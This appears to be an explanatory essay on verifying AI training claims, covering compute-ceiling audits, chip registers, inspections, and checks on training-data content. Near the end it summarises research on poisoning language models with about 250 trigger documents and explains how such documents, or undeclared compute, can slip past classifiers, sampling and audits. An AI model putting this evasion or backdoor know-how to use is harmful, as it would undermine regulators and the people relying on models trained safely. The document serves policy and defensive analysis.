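A ceiling on compute is the easiest claim to check, because a trainer can't exceed it by much within the declared run without using a larger model, more data or more steps. Peigné and colleagues argue that each of these changes leaves a trace that a few well-chosen checks will find. Their argument doesn't cover compute used earlier to train the starting weights, or compute on undeclared chips.

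### The running counter

As a formula, the public running total F is:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F(step t), with F(t) never above the declared maximum

F(step t) is the number of operations in step t according to the training specification. For example, a small hypothetical model has 1 billion parameters and a training compute ceiling of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. It reads 1 million tokens per step before step 4 and 2 million per step from step 4 onward.

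| Step | Compute in this step | Running total | Under the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.6 × 10¹⁶ | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | Yes |
| 3 | 0.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | Yes |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ | Yes |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | No |

No valid proof exists for step 5, so the trainer has to stop after step 4.

The addition and comparison take fewer than 100 constraints, while a full-step proof takes about 2.6 × 10¹³. The trainer normally proves only the steps the auditor picks, but the total has to include the steps in between. Proving just the additions for all 1.2 million steps of a large run would take about 10⁸ constraints, or a fraction of a second at the assumed speed. Linking them to the public record would also require some hashing.

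The compute total is only as accurate as the specification, so the auditor uses the other checks to test whether the real run is larger than the declared one.

### A larger model

A trainer can make a model wider, by enlarging its grids of weights, or deeper, by adding layers.

The Merkle tree over the starting weights reveals a model that is wider than declared, because the tree's shape depends on the number of weights. Suppose the trainer declares a 4 × 4 grid of weights but uses a 4 × 6 one. A tree over 16 weights has four levels of hashing, and a tree over 24 has five. When the auditor asks to see one weight, the trainer's proof has five hashes instead of the specified four, so the check fails. Peigné and colleagues conclude that opening a single weight during the genesis proof is enough.

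That is true only if the trainer commits to the weights it will train. It could instead commit to a smaller decoy, pass the genesis proof with it, and then train the wide model. The auditor would then have to rely on the network tap. If the trainer's record describes the decoy, its fingerprints won't match the traffic, and if it describes the real model, the grids will be the wrong size. The volume of traffic would also reveal the larger model, because enlarging both sides of every grid by 25% adds 56% more weights, and the machines have to exchange gradients for all of them.

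If a model has more layers than declared, its calculations don't match the specification. Suppose the trainer declares 126 layers but runs 140. In the specification, the output of layer 126 goes to the output head, the final operation that turns it into a prediction. In the real model, it goes to layer 127, so the declared calculation doesn't give the model's prediction. The backward pass doesn't match either, because the gradient reaching layer 126 has come through 14 undeclared layers.

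The auditor should run this check on the end of the network, since a check of layer 60 alone would pass. The auditor can use any training step, because the extra layers are present in all of them. A network with even one extra layer, which adds less than 1% to the compute, would fail.

### More data

The specification's seed determines which documents belong in each step. The auditor picks a step, asks the trainer to open part of the input to the first layer, and checks that it comes from the right documents. If the trainer really uses α times as much data as it declared, only 1/α of the steps use declared documents. The chance that Q random checks find at least one of the others is

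1 − α^−Q

Peigné and colleagues calculate the first three rows below, and the same formula gives the last two:

| Data used, compared with declaration | Steps with undeclared data | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 90% | 2 |
| 2 times | 50% | 7 |
| 1.1 times | 9% | 49 |
| 1.01 times | 1% | 463 |
| 1.001 times | 0.1% | 4,608 |

The formula assumes that undeclared documents fill whole steps. But a trainer who replaces declared documents with undeclared ones breaks the commitment to the dataset without using extra compute, so the ceiling still holds. To use more compute, the trainer has to take extra steps or add undeclared documents to a step without removing declared ones.

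Added documents are harder to find, because the declared ones are still there and the trainer can open them correctly. But the gradient averages over the whole batch, so the extra documents would change nearly every entry in it. To detect them, the auditor would have to check a few entries across every token in a step. The paper's compute-only budget doesn't include this check, but by the paper's figures, checking one entry over a batch of 16 million tokens would cost about $30.

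### More steps

Machines in a cluster exchange data in a fixed pattern at every step, so the auditor can count steps from the tap's record and compare the count with the declared number, without a cryptographic proof. If each step involves 500 exchanges and the trainer declares 1,000 steps, the tap should record 500,000 exchanges. A count of 550,000 means the run took 100 more steps than declared.

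The numbers won't match exactly in an honest run, though. After a crash, the trainer goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. If 400 crashes each force the trainer to repeat 50 steps, the tap will record 20,000 extra steps, or 1.7% of a run of 1.2 million. The trainer also repeats steps to answer the auditor's challenges. With deterministic training, an exact repeat produces the same traffic as the original, so the auditor can match it to an earlier entry in the record and treat only unmatched steps as extra training.

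### What a compute-only audit costs

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a compute-only audit would cost $15,000–25,000, compared with $7–14 million for 500–1,000 full-step checks. Most of the cheaper audit's cost is for the genesis proof, and the rest is for about ten checks of the input data and the count of steps.

On a $100 million training run, the auditor's cost is about $20,000, or 0.02% of the budget. The trainer would pay far more, because this figure excludes the taps and the trainer's own overhead of 2–10%.

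Ten input checks would have a 99.9% chance of catching a trainer who doubled its data, but only a 61% chance of catching one who added 10%. Peigné and colleagues keep the multimillion-dollar budget as their default, partly because a formal analysis could still reveal cases that the cheap checks miss.

### Work that the tap doesn't record

The argument depends on taps covering every link between machines. A trainer with one unmonitored cable could send work to other machines and bring back the results.

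The tap can't reach inside a machine, so the chips there could also do other work as long as the declared messages leaving the machine stayed the same.

One machine could do little hidden computation. The European Commission puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, a machine's eight chips would perform about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days, less than 0.1% of a ceiling of 4.5 × 10²⁵. To train a large hidden model, many machines would have to combine their results by sending data over the cables. A trainer might send this data rarely and disguise it, so the auditor needs an explanation for all the traffic, not just the messages it samples.

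### Models and methods that don't fit the counter

The checks that take little effort also assume dense pre-training. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. An estimate based on all the parameters would overstate its compute about thirtyfold, so the estimate has to use only the active ones.

This gives the trainer another way to hide compute. Kimi K2 chooses eight experts (parts of the network) to process each token. If a trainer declared eight and used 16, it would double the compute in those parts without adding weights or layers, so the checks on the model's size would pass. To catch this, the auditor would need the record of expert choices, which the design still lacks.

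Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on hard problems, counts the compute for failed attempts as well as correct ones. If the model needs 20 equally long attempts to get one correct answer, generating them takes 40 operations per parameter for every six spent on training. A trainer could double the number of attempts without changing the number of weight updates. The auditor therefore needs a reliable count of discarded answers to include them in the compute total.

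Counting operations in hardware would work for any architecture. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a secure device beside each chip that logs the chip's operations and attaches the log to any data it sends. The log has a separate entry for each chip to avoid double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip kept a single total, B would send back a total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, and A would add its 2,000 again and report 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in all.

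A log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes. But this method needs new secure hardware, and it could miss work whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at an answer.

### What the counter should include

The declaration also has to specify which operations count. Chips often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass to save memory. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports that its pre-training runs used about 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of six, mainly for this reason. That is 39% more compute for the same model and data.

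The European Commission lets developers leave recalculation out of their compute totals. The counter can reasonably leave it out too, because recalculation adds nothing to what the model learns. But a trainer could then claim that chip time spent on something else went to recalculation. The specification should therefore state which results the chips recalculate, so that the auditor can work out how long the run should take.

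Chip time is only a rough guide to compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates from hardware and from the model's design can differ by a factor of two, and suggests treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a false report. A regulator could make this comparison today, without taps or proofs, but it would catch only very large violations.

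A ceiling also needs a rule for restarts. Erben and colleagues would exclude discarded branches of a run and failed experiments, but under a ceiling that would let a trainer count only the best of several attempts. It would be safer to count any restart with new data or settings and exclude exact repeats after a crash, which the auditor can recognise by their fingerprints. Counting the exact repeats too would be simpler and probably wouldn't hurt honest trainers much. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures during Llama 3 training reduced the effective use of the chips by only about 1%.

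Evaluation runs use little compute because they need only a forward pass. Testing a 405-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens after every 1,000 steps would add less than 0.03% to its training compute. Logging the tests matters more than the compute they use, because otherwise the trainer could pass off training as testing. A test leaves the weights unchanged, so their fingerprint should be the same before and after.

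### Overruns close to the ceiling

Small overruns in data take many more checks to catch than large ones, but each check costs at most $12. Catching a 0.1% overrun takes 4,608 checks, which would cost at most about $55,000.

The choice of counting rule could easily change the compute total by more than a small overrun. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed count by Erben and colleagues is about 6% higher than the count from the simple rule. Unless the declaration specifies the rule, a trainer who is 5% over the ceiling can claim to have counted differently.

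Small overruns are the hardest to detect, but they also do the least harm, because a model's performance rises smoothly and slowly with compute. A 1% overrun on a ceiling of 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is enough to train the European Commission's example model with 3.8 billion parameters six times but would barely improve a model trained at the ceiling.

A regulator that needs a firm limit can require trainers to declare a ceiling below it. For a limit of 4.5 × 10²⁵, the regulator could allow trainers to declare at most 4.09 × 10²⁵. A trainer would then have to exceed its declaration by 10% to reach the limit. If it did so with undeclared data, 49 input checks would catch it 99% of the time.

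## Compute outside the declared run

A developer that keeps a declared run under its compute ceiling can still build a larger model by doing part of the training elsewhere. It could start from weights it had already trained, report one long run as several short ones, or use chips and sites that the auditor doesn't know about. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the rules in the EU, the US and the UK provided no independent technical way to check whether developers had disclosed all relevant runs.

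### Starting weights that already contain training

If a run's initial weights came from an undeclared run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the public compute counter would still start at zero. The genesis proof would still pass, because it starts from whatever weights the trainer committed to.

Shavit's remedy is to make trainers generate the initial weights from a short seed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, rates this as highly feasible and less than a year away. In its version, the auditor regenerates the weights from the seed and compares them with the declared ones.

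Peigné and colleagues leave the check to a later version of their design. It is harder for them because their auditor can't see the model's architecture and so can't simply regenerate the weights. Small differences between programs can also make an honest trainer fail the check. Random number generators usually produce evenly spread numbers, but trainers often want weights that follow a bell curve, so a formula has to convert the numbers. Two correct programs may round differently during the conversion or store the results in a different order, and either difference would change the Merkle root.

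If each weight depended only on the seed and the weight's position, the trainer could prove that a random sample of weights came from the seed, instead of proving it for all 405 billion. A sample of 459 would have a 99% chance of exposing a change to 1% of the weights. That 1% is about 4 billion weights, enough in principle to hold the European Commission's example model with 3.8 billion parameters. Such a model would add about 0.2% to the compute of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so the sample is large enough to enforce a compute ceiling. Enforcing a rule against training on dangerous data would require a larger sample.

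### One long run reported as several

A trainer could use 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP while keeping each reported run below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. It would report five runs of 0.9 × 10²⁵ each, with each later run starting from the previous run's final weights. A rule requiring every run to start from seeded weights would prevent this, because only the first run could comply.

But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning normally start from a trained model, so regulators can't require seeded weights for every run. A declaration for such a run could identify its parent run instead. The auditor would check that the initial weights match the final fingerprint in the parent's record, and the compute counter would start at the parent's total. In the example, the counter would reach 1.8 × 10²⁵ by the end of the second run, well over the threshold. Peigné and colleagues outline a similar link for reinforcement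 learning, but extending their design to reinforcement learning is an open problem.

Older models have no verified record to link to. For a public model, the regulator could hash the published weights and use the best available estimate of the model's training compute, such as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. For a private model, the regulator would have to rely on the trainer's own figure or refuse to accept the model as a starting point. A trainer that averages the weights of several models should have to add up the compute used to train all of them. None of these measures would catch a trainer that carries over earlier training by training a new model on another model's outputs.

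### Accounting for every chip

The auditor can also check whether declared work accounts for all the time on every known chip, since any leftover time could go to a hidden run. For example, a site with 10,000 H100s has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. Suppose its owner declares 15 million for training, 6 million for inference (running finished models), 1 million for non-AI work and 1 million for idle time and repairs. The other 1 million chip-hours are unaccounted for and could supply 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at half of peak speed.

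The totals have to match very closely. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, estimates that the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power. In mid-2026, the largest training run listed by the research group Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Running at half of peak speed, 1% of that computing power could complete six runs of that size in a year.

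Even perfectly matching totals don't rule out a hidden run, because an owner could label training as inference. The online essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse figures, such as total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, are not enough to prevent covert development. The auditor also has to check what the chips were doing.

**Inference.** Under Cankaya's proposal, AI companies would have to record both training and inference (the work their models do for users) in enough detail to identify every forward pass. They would also have to commit to those records and let an auditor check a random sample. The auditor could replay the sampled answers exactly, as Cankaya has done with a small model. Shavit suggests a simpler check, which compares the weights in a chip's memory with those of a declared model. They should match, because inference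 leaves the weights unchanged.

These requirements would affect many companies that never train a frontier model. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top labs, so the auditor would also need cloud companies and their customers to cooperate.

**Non-AI work.** AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell such work from training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from auditing at first. The auditor could then rule out violations only on the remaining chips, and would have to press owners to reduce the exemptions over time.

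Software classifiers look for signs of training in a chip's power use, memory use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for one set of classifiers, but only when the chips' users weren't trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on disguised training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers describes a newer classifier and a method for building versions that detect disguised training. Even an error rate of a few per cent would leave far more uncertainty than the 1% that could hide six frontier runs, so a classifier is better suited to choosing which chips to investigate.

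Baker and colleagues suggest that an auditor could send random data to a cluster and confirm that, at a given moment, most of its memory holds either those data or the weights of a declared model. That would leave little memory for training another large model. Regulators could instead try to stop the results of hidden work from leaving a facility. MIRI describes a device that removes hidden messages from all traffic entering or leaving the facility and fingerprints the rest for later checks.

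In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose secure chips that could certify that no model above a compute threshold has ever been trained on a particular set of devices. Engineers still have to solve several technical problems before they can build these chips, and the certificate would cover only chips with the new hardware.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

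Shavit calculated how many chips an auditor would have to inspect to find a hidden run. An inspector confirms a chip's serial number, reads the weight fingerprints that its firmware has saved, and looks for signs of tampering. Owners have to keep training transcripts even for small runs, because a fingerprint alone doesn't show how large the run was.

The number of inspections needed in each period is

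s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T)

where

q = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

The terms are:

- p: the desired chance of catching at least one chip from the run
- H: the compute limit, in FLOP
- a: the number of operations one chip can perform in a day
- T: the length of the run in days
- C: the number of chips the owner has
- Tₘ: the length of an inspection period in days
- f: the average number of fingerprints each chip saves per day

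A run of H operations in T days needs at least H / (a × T) chips, and dividing that number by C gives their share of the owner's stock. The last bracket is the chance that a chip saves at least one fingerprint during an inspection period. Multiplying this chance by the share gives q, the chance that one random inspection finds evidence of the run. The rest is the formula for spot checks on training steps, with Tₘ / T spreading the inspections over the run.

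In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and saves a fingerprint every ten days on average. With a run lasting a year and inspection periods of 30 days, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The run needs at least 314 chips, or 0.314% of the stock.
2. About 95% of them save a fingerprint in any 30-day period.
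3. One random inspection therefore has a 0.298% chance of finding evidence.
4. A 90% chance of detection takes 771 inspections a year, or about 63 per period.

The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. Fingerprints from the first 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations can't prove a violation, because the trainer could have legally stopped there. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps a trainer avoid detection, because the auditor gets more chances to inspect each chip.

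Shavit also imagined a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a run of the same size would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

His imagined stock is equivalent to 30 million H100s, which is more than the 20 million that You estimated in May 2026. With 20 million, the number of inspectors falls to about 154:

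| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Compute limit | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Shavit's example) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 232,000 | 232 |
| 20 million (May 2026) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 154,000 | 154 |
| 60 million | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 463,000 | 463 |
| 20 million | 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.54 million | 1,540 |
| 20 million | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,100 | 3 |

Faster chips don't change the number of inspections needed unless total capacity also grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the roughly 800,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 each. If all the world's AI chips were that fast, the same capacity would take 8 million chips instead of 20 million. A hidden run would also need only 40% as many chips, so its share of the stock would stay the same, and so would the number of inspections.

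Growth in total capacity raises the number of inspectors needed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it tripled again from 20 million, the auditor would need about 463 inspectors. Lowering the limit tenfold would require ten times as many inspectors, and regulators may have to lower it as better training methods make smaller runs more dangerous. Finding only runs as large as Grok 4's would take about three inspectors.

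The calculation assumes that a hidden run uses its chips at peak speed. At half that speed, the run would need twice as many chips, so the auditor could find it with half as many inspections. The more serious assumption is that every chip has the logging firmware. Shavit warned in 2023 that owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that it might be impossible to add the necessary security features to many of them. The stock of such chips is much larger now.

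### Registering the chips

Random inspections also require a complete list of chips. Shavit proposes a directory that starts at the factories. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors would count what each factory produces and follow the chips through cutting and packaging to their first owner. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would then report every sale or loss, and random inspections would test whether the directory was still accurate.

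Public data fall far short of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. The estimate covers sales, so it doesn't show where any particular chip is, and it leaves out smaller chip designers.

A register could quickly cover much of the world's AI compute, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the other 29% is more than 4 million H100-equivalents, out of a world total of 15 million. About 32,000 H100-equivalents, running for a year at half of peak speed, could do a training run as large as Grok 4's.

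Once a chip is registered, the auditor must be able to confirm its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if owners let them in, while remote checks would depend on location features built into the chips.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Chips missing from the register still need electricity and cooling. Ansari notes that governments can use electricity data to find large clusters and infrared images to spot the heat from undeclared data centres. These methods work better for larger runs. Epoch AI lists a data centre with the computing power of 700,000 H100s and an electrical capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP completed in 100 days at half of peak speed would need about 180 megawatts, which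 is hard to hide. Under the same conditions, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need less than 4 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary small data centre.

Power use also can't show whether a site is training AI or doing other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Finding smaller sites would therefore depend heavily on people. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six layers of verification. MIRI says whistleblower protections are easy to introduce because they require no new technology. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that intelligence agencies could search for secret training directly. None of these methods can prove that no undeclared site exists.

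### Training spread over many sites

A trainer could also avoid building one large site. In ordinary training, the chips exchange gradients at every step, so they need very fast connections. Some newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, which requires much less communication. Ansari notes that developers have already trained models across continents this way.

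This creates a problem for rules that apply only to large clusters. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 90,000 H100s, below that limit, could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for reporting a training run, in 26 days at half of peak speed. Much lower limits leave gaps too. If a rule exempted sites with up to 16 H100s, 40 such sites could together perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at half of peak speed, ignoring any efficiency lost by splitting the work between them.

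According to MIRI's summary, Robi Rahman studied distributed training using simulations based on published training experiments. He found that it could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold on hardware too small to trigger monitoring. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than $4 billion of hardware. That cost would deter many developers, but a state or a very large company could afford it. The findings come from simulations and don't show that anyone has secretly trained a frontier model this way.

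*The Closing Window* lists several possible responses. Regulators could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder for each site to hold a copy of a large model. They could also lower the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster, but would then have to track many more owners. Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled trainer might disguise them. Cloud companies could count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a threshold, a proposal Ansari credits to Egan and Heim. A customer could still divide its work among several companies unless they shared their counts.

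Splitting a run among sites gives a trainer no advantage against random inspections of registered chips. Shavit's formula depends on how many chips the run uses, not where they are, and a less efficient distributed run needs more chips. Inspections can miss chips in exempt small clusters and chips missing from the register. MIRI therefore recommends tracking chips, limiting unregistered hardware and setting up whistleblower programmes.

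Honest trainers also increasingly use several data centres for one run, which the design by Peigné and colleagues doesn't yet cover. The sites' clocks may be out of sync, and the auditor would have to combine fingerprints from all the sites even if one site's fingerprints were falsified.

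## Checking what the training data contain

A ceiling on compute limits something the auditor can count. A rule about data usually aims to keep something out of the model, such as knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous, and nobody can count that directly. The sample declaration for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B therefore uses a stand-in: a named classifier may flag at most 1 in 1,000 training documents. It is easy to read three different claims into that line:

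- The run trains on the dataset under the published Merkle root and on nothing else.
- The named classifier flags at most 0.1% of that dataset.
- The dataset contains nothing that would teach the model the forbidden knowledge.

With proofs, a trainer can support its claims about the dataset's use and the classifier's results to a stated level of confidence. Those proofs don't establish that the dataset is free of forbidden material, because classifiers make mistakes and even a few hundred documents can change a model.

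### Whether the run used the committed dataset

The auditor tests this with the same random checks of the input data as for a compute ceiling. Akgül and colleagues have built a working system for light fine-tuning that proves every training step instead of a sample. Each proof shows that the step's batch came from the committed dataset. Proving one step took 17–31 seconds with texts of 2,048 tokens. The system then combines all the proofs into one of 4–6 megabytes, which an auditor can check in under 0.2 seconds.

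The system also enforces quotas for categories of data, and the experiments recorded no violations. But it counts documents by the categories the trainer lists for them. A trainer who labels a virology paper as cooking can still produce a valid proof of having respected the virology quota. To check the label, a person or program has to look at the document.

### Running the classifier inside the proof

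Peigné and colleagues outline such a check in a footnote. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. The trainer publishes the dataset's root, the classifier's fingerprint and the limit on flagged documents.
2. The auditor picks random positions in the dataset.
3. For each position, the trainer proves that a certain document sits there and that the named classifier, run on that document, gives a certain verdict.
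4. The auditor counts the flagged documents and uses a statistical bound to estimate the share in the whole dataset.

The auditor sees the verdicts but not the documents. The dataset already exists, so the trainer can complete all four steps before training starts. A claim about the classifier is therefore one of the few that an auditor can settle in advance.

The proofs should be fairly cheap. According to Peigné and colleagues, a system called zkLLM can prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. If the time falls in proportion to the model's size, a classifier with 400 million parameters would take about 30 seconds per document, which costs less than two cents at $2 per chip-hour. Long documents would cost more because the classifier has to process them in several pieces. The classifier doesn't have to match the rounding of the training chips, so the declaration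 can define it in whole-number arithmetic, which suits zero-knowledge proofs.

The declaration has to specify the classifier's cutoff as well as its weights, because a trainer who could choose the cutoff afterwards could meet almost any limit. The classifier gives each document a score, and the cutoff determines which documents are flagged. In *Deep Ignorance*, raising the cutoff from 0.0105 to 0.5 reduced the share of documents removed from the final stage of training from about 5% to 2%.

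The declaration must also define what counts as one document. If a trainer joins 1,000 forbidden texts into one long file, the classifier flags one document instead of 1,000. Counting pieces of a fixed length, such as 1,000 tokens, would prevent this.

### How many documents to sample

Peigné and colleagues suggest a general rule called Hoeffding's inequality for the statistical bound. For a random sample of n documents, the chance that the true share of flagged documents exceeds the sample's share by more than ε is at most

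e^(−2nε²)

For 99% confidence and a margin of 0.1 percentage point, the auditor sets this to 1% and ε to 0.001:

n = ln(100) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 2.3 million documents

Even a sample that large may not show that the trainer met a limit of 0.1%. If the classifier flags 0.02% of the sample, the auditor can conclude only that it flags less than 0.12% of the dataset. Because the margin is as large as the limit, the auditor can't confirm that the trainer met it if the classifier flags even one document in the sample.

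Hoeffding's inequality requires so many documents because it has to work for any share, including 50%, where random samples vary most. Samples vary much less when the share is close to zero, so an auditor who uses exact probabilities can draw a smaller sample. If the classifier would flag 0.1% of the dataset, the formula for spot checks on steps gives a chance of just under 1% of drawing 4,603 documents with no flags. A sample of that size with no flags therefore supports the claim with 99% confidence, using 500 times fewer documents than Hoeffding's inequality requires.

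The zero-flag test is hard on honest trainers, however. A dataset with a true share of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail it 90% of the time. A larger sample that tolerates some flags is fairer:

| Test for a limit of 0.1% | Documents | Flags allowed | Chance that a dataset with 0.05% passes | Rough proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 4,603 | 0 | 10% | $80 |
| Some flags | 63,300 | 45 | 99% | $1,100 |
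| Hoeffding | 2.3 million | 0 | Almost none | $38,000 |

A dataset at the limit passes each of these tests at most 1% of the time. The middle test looks like the sensible choice, and its cost is negligible compared with that of a $100 million training run. So a trainer can cheaply and convincingly prove a claim about how a classifier labels its data, provided the auditor picks the sample after the trainer has committed to a single version of the dataset.

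### A few hundred documents among a billion

A limit of 0.1% still permits a million flagged documents in a dataset of a billion. Whether that matters depends on how many documents it takes to change a model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. These documents trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

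The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other sets of experiments. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, fine-tuning made a model comply with harmful requests only when they contained the trigger.

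Souly and colleagues didn't train models above 13 billion parameters from scratch, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, so the experiments don't show that a model could learn a difficult skill, such as planning laboratory work, from 250 documents. But they do show that a tiny share of the data can have a lasting effect, so a limit on the share can't rule out such effects.

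Suppose that 250 such documents are hidden in a dataset of a billion. The chance that a random sample contains at least one is:

| Documents sampled | Chance of drawing at least one | Rough proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4,603 | 0.1% | $80 |
| 63,300 | 1.6% | $1,100 |
| 2.3 million | 44% | $38,000 |
| 12 million | 95% | $200,000 |
| 1 billion | 100% | $17 million |

Sampling catches a poisoned document only if the classifier also flags it. If the classifier flags half of the poisoned documents, a 95% chance of catching at least one requires sampling 24 million documents. A classifier trained to spot dangerous biology would probably flag none of those in this study, which consisted of ordinary text followed by a trigger and gibberish.

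To exclude rare documents, a rule has to forbid flagged documents altogether, and auditors have to investigate every one they find. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000, a trainer with one flagged document among 12 million would pass.

The trainer may not know that the poisoned documents are there. Souly and colleagues are mainly concerned with outsiders who plant text on the public web and wait for developers to collect it. An honest trainer could therefore commit to a poisoned dataset, train on exactly that dataset, and pass every check.

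A dishonest trainer could also leave the documents out of the committed dataset and train on them anyway. A run of 15.6 trillion tokens contains about 1.9 billion texts of 8,192 tokens. If the trainer swaps 250 of these for undeclared ones, the auditor needs about 23 million random openings for a 95% chance of finding one, or about 19 in every step of a 1.2-million-step run. If the trainer adds documents without removing any, the auditor has to check gradients across whole batches, at about $30 each. If the additions affect 250 steps, the same chance of finding one would require about 14,400 checks, or $430,000. Memorisation tests can't detect documents the auditor doesn't know about.

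### Checking every document

Samples are poor at finding rare documents, so an auditor might prefer to classify the whole dataset. The $17 million cost of a billion zero-knowledge proofs is only slightly above the top of the $7–14 million range that Peigné and colleagues budget for full-step checks in a general audit.

Re-running the classifier in a guarded room would cost far less. The filtering pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* added only 0.83% to the compute for training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. It first searched every document for keywords, then ran the classifier only on the roughly 8% that contained at least two. Running a similar classifier on every document in a 15.6-trillion-token dataset would take roughly 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 14,000 hours on an H100 at half of peak speed, or $29,000. But the auditor's machines would have to read the trainer's entire dataset, an exposure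 that zero-knowledge proofs avoid.

Either way, the auditor could establish that the named classifier flags nothing in the dataset. This would eliminate sampling uncertainty but not the classifier's mistakes.

### Documents that the classifier passes

*Deep Ignorance* gives unusually detailed figures on those mistakes. The team wanted to remove biology text that could help someone build a weapon, and used a harmless but related set of research papers as a substitute target. In its tests, the keyword filter caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were on target.

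A filter with a 98% success rate can still miss many documents. If a dataset of a billion documents includes 100,000 on a forbidden topic, the filter catches 98,000 and misses 2,000, eight times as many as the poisoning experiments needed. The trainer can delete everything the filter flags and then give a valid proof that the filter flags nothing in the remaining dataset, which still contains the 2,000 missed documents.

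The real rate could well be lower. The team built the keyword list from scientific papers, and most of the target documents in its tests were papers from the same collection or a language model's rewrites of them as lectures, exams and articles. The main training text was in English, and nobody was trying to get past the filter.

Regulators could demand a stricter filter, but it would also remove more harmless text. The keyword filter alone removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. A rule that forbids any flagged document would make trainers delete everything the filter flags, and they would resist losing that much science.

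Peigné and colleagues use the term "semantic smuggling" for hiding forbidden content inside the committed dataset. Unlike extra compute, it leaves no trace in the size of the model or the number of training steps. They conclude that catching it takes denser sampling, but checking more documents helps only if the classifier can recognise the forbidden content in them.

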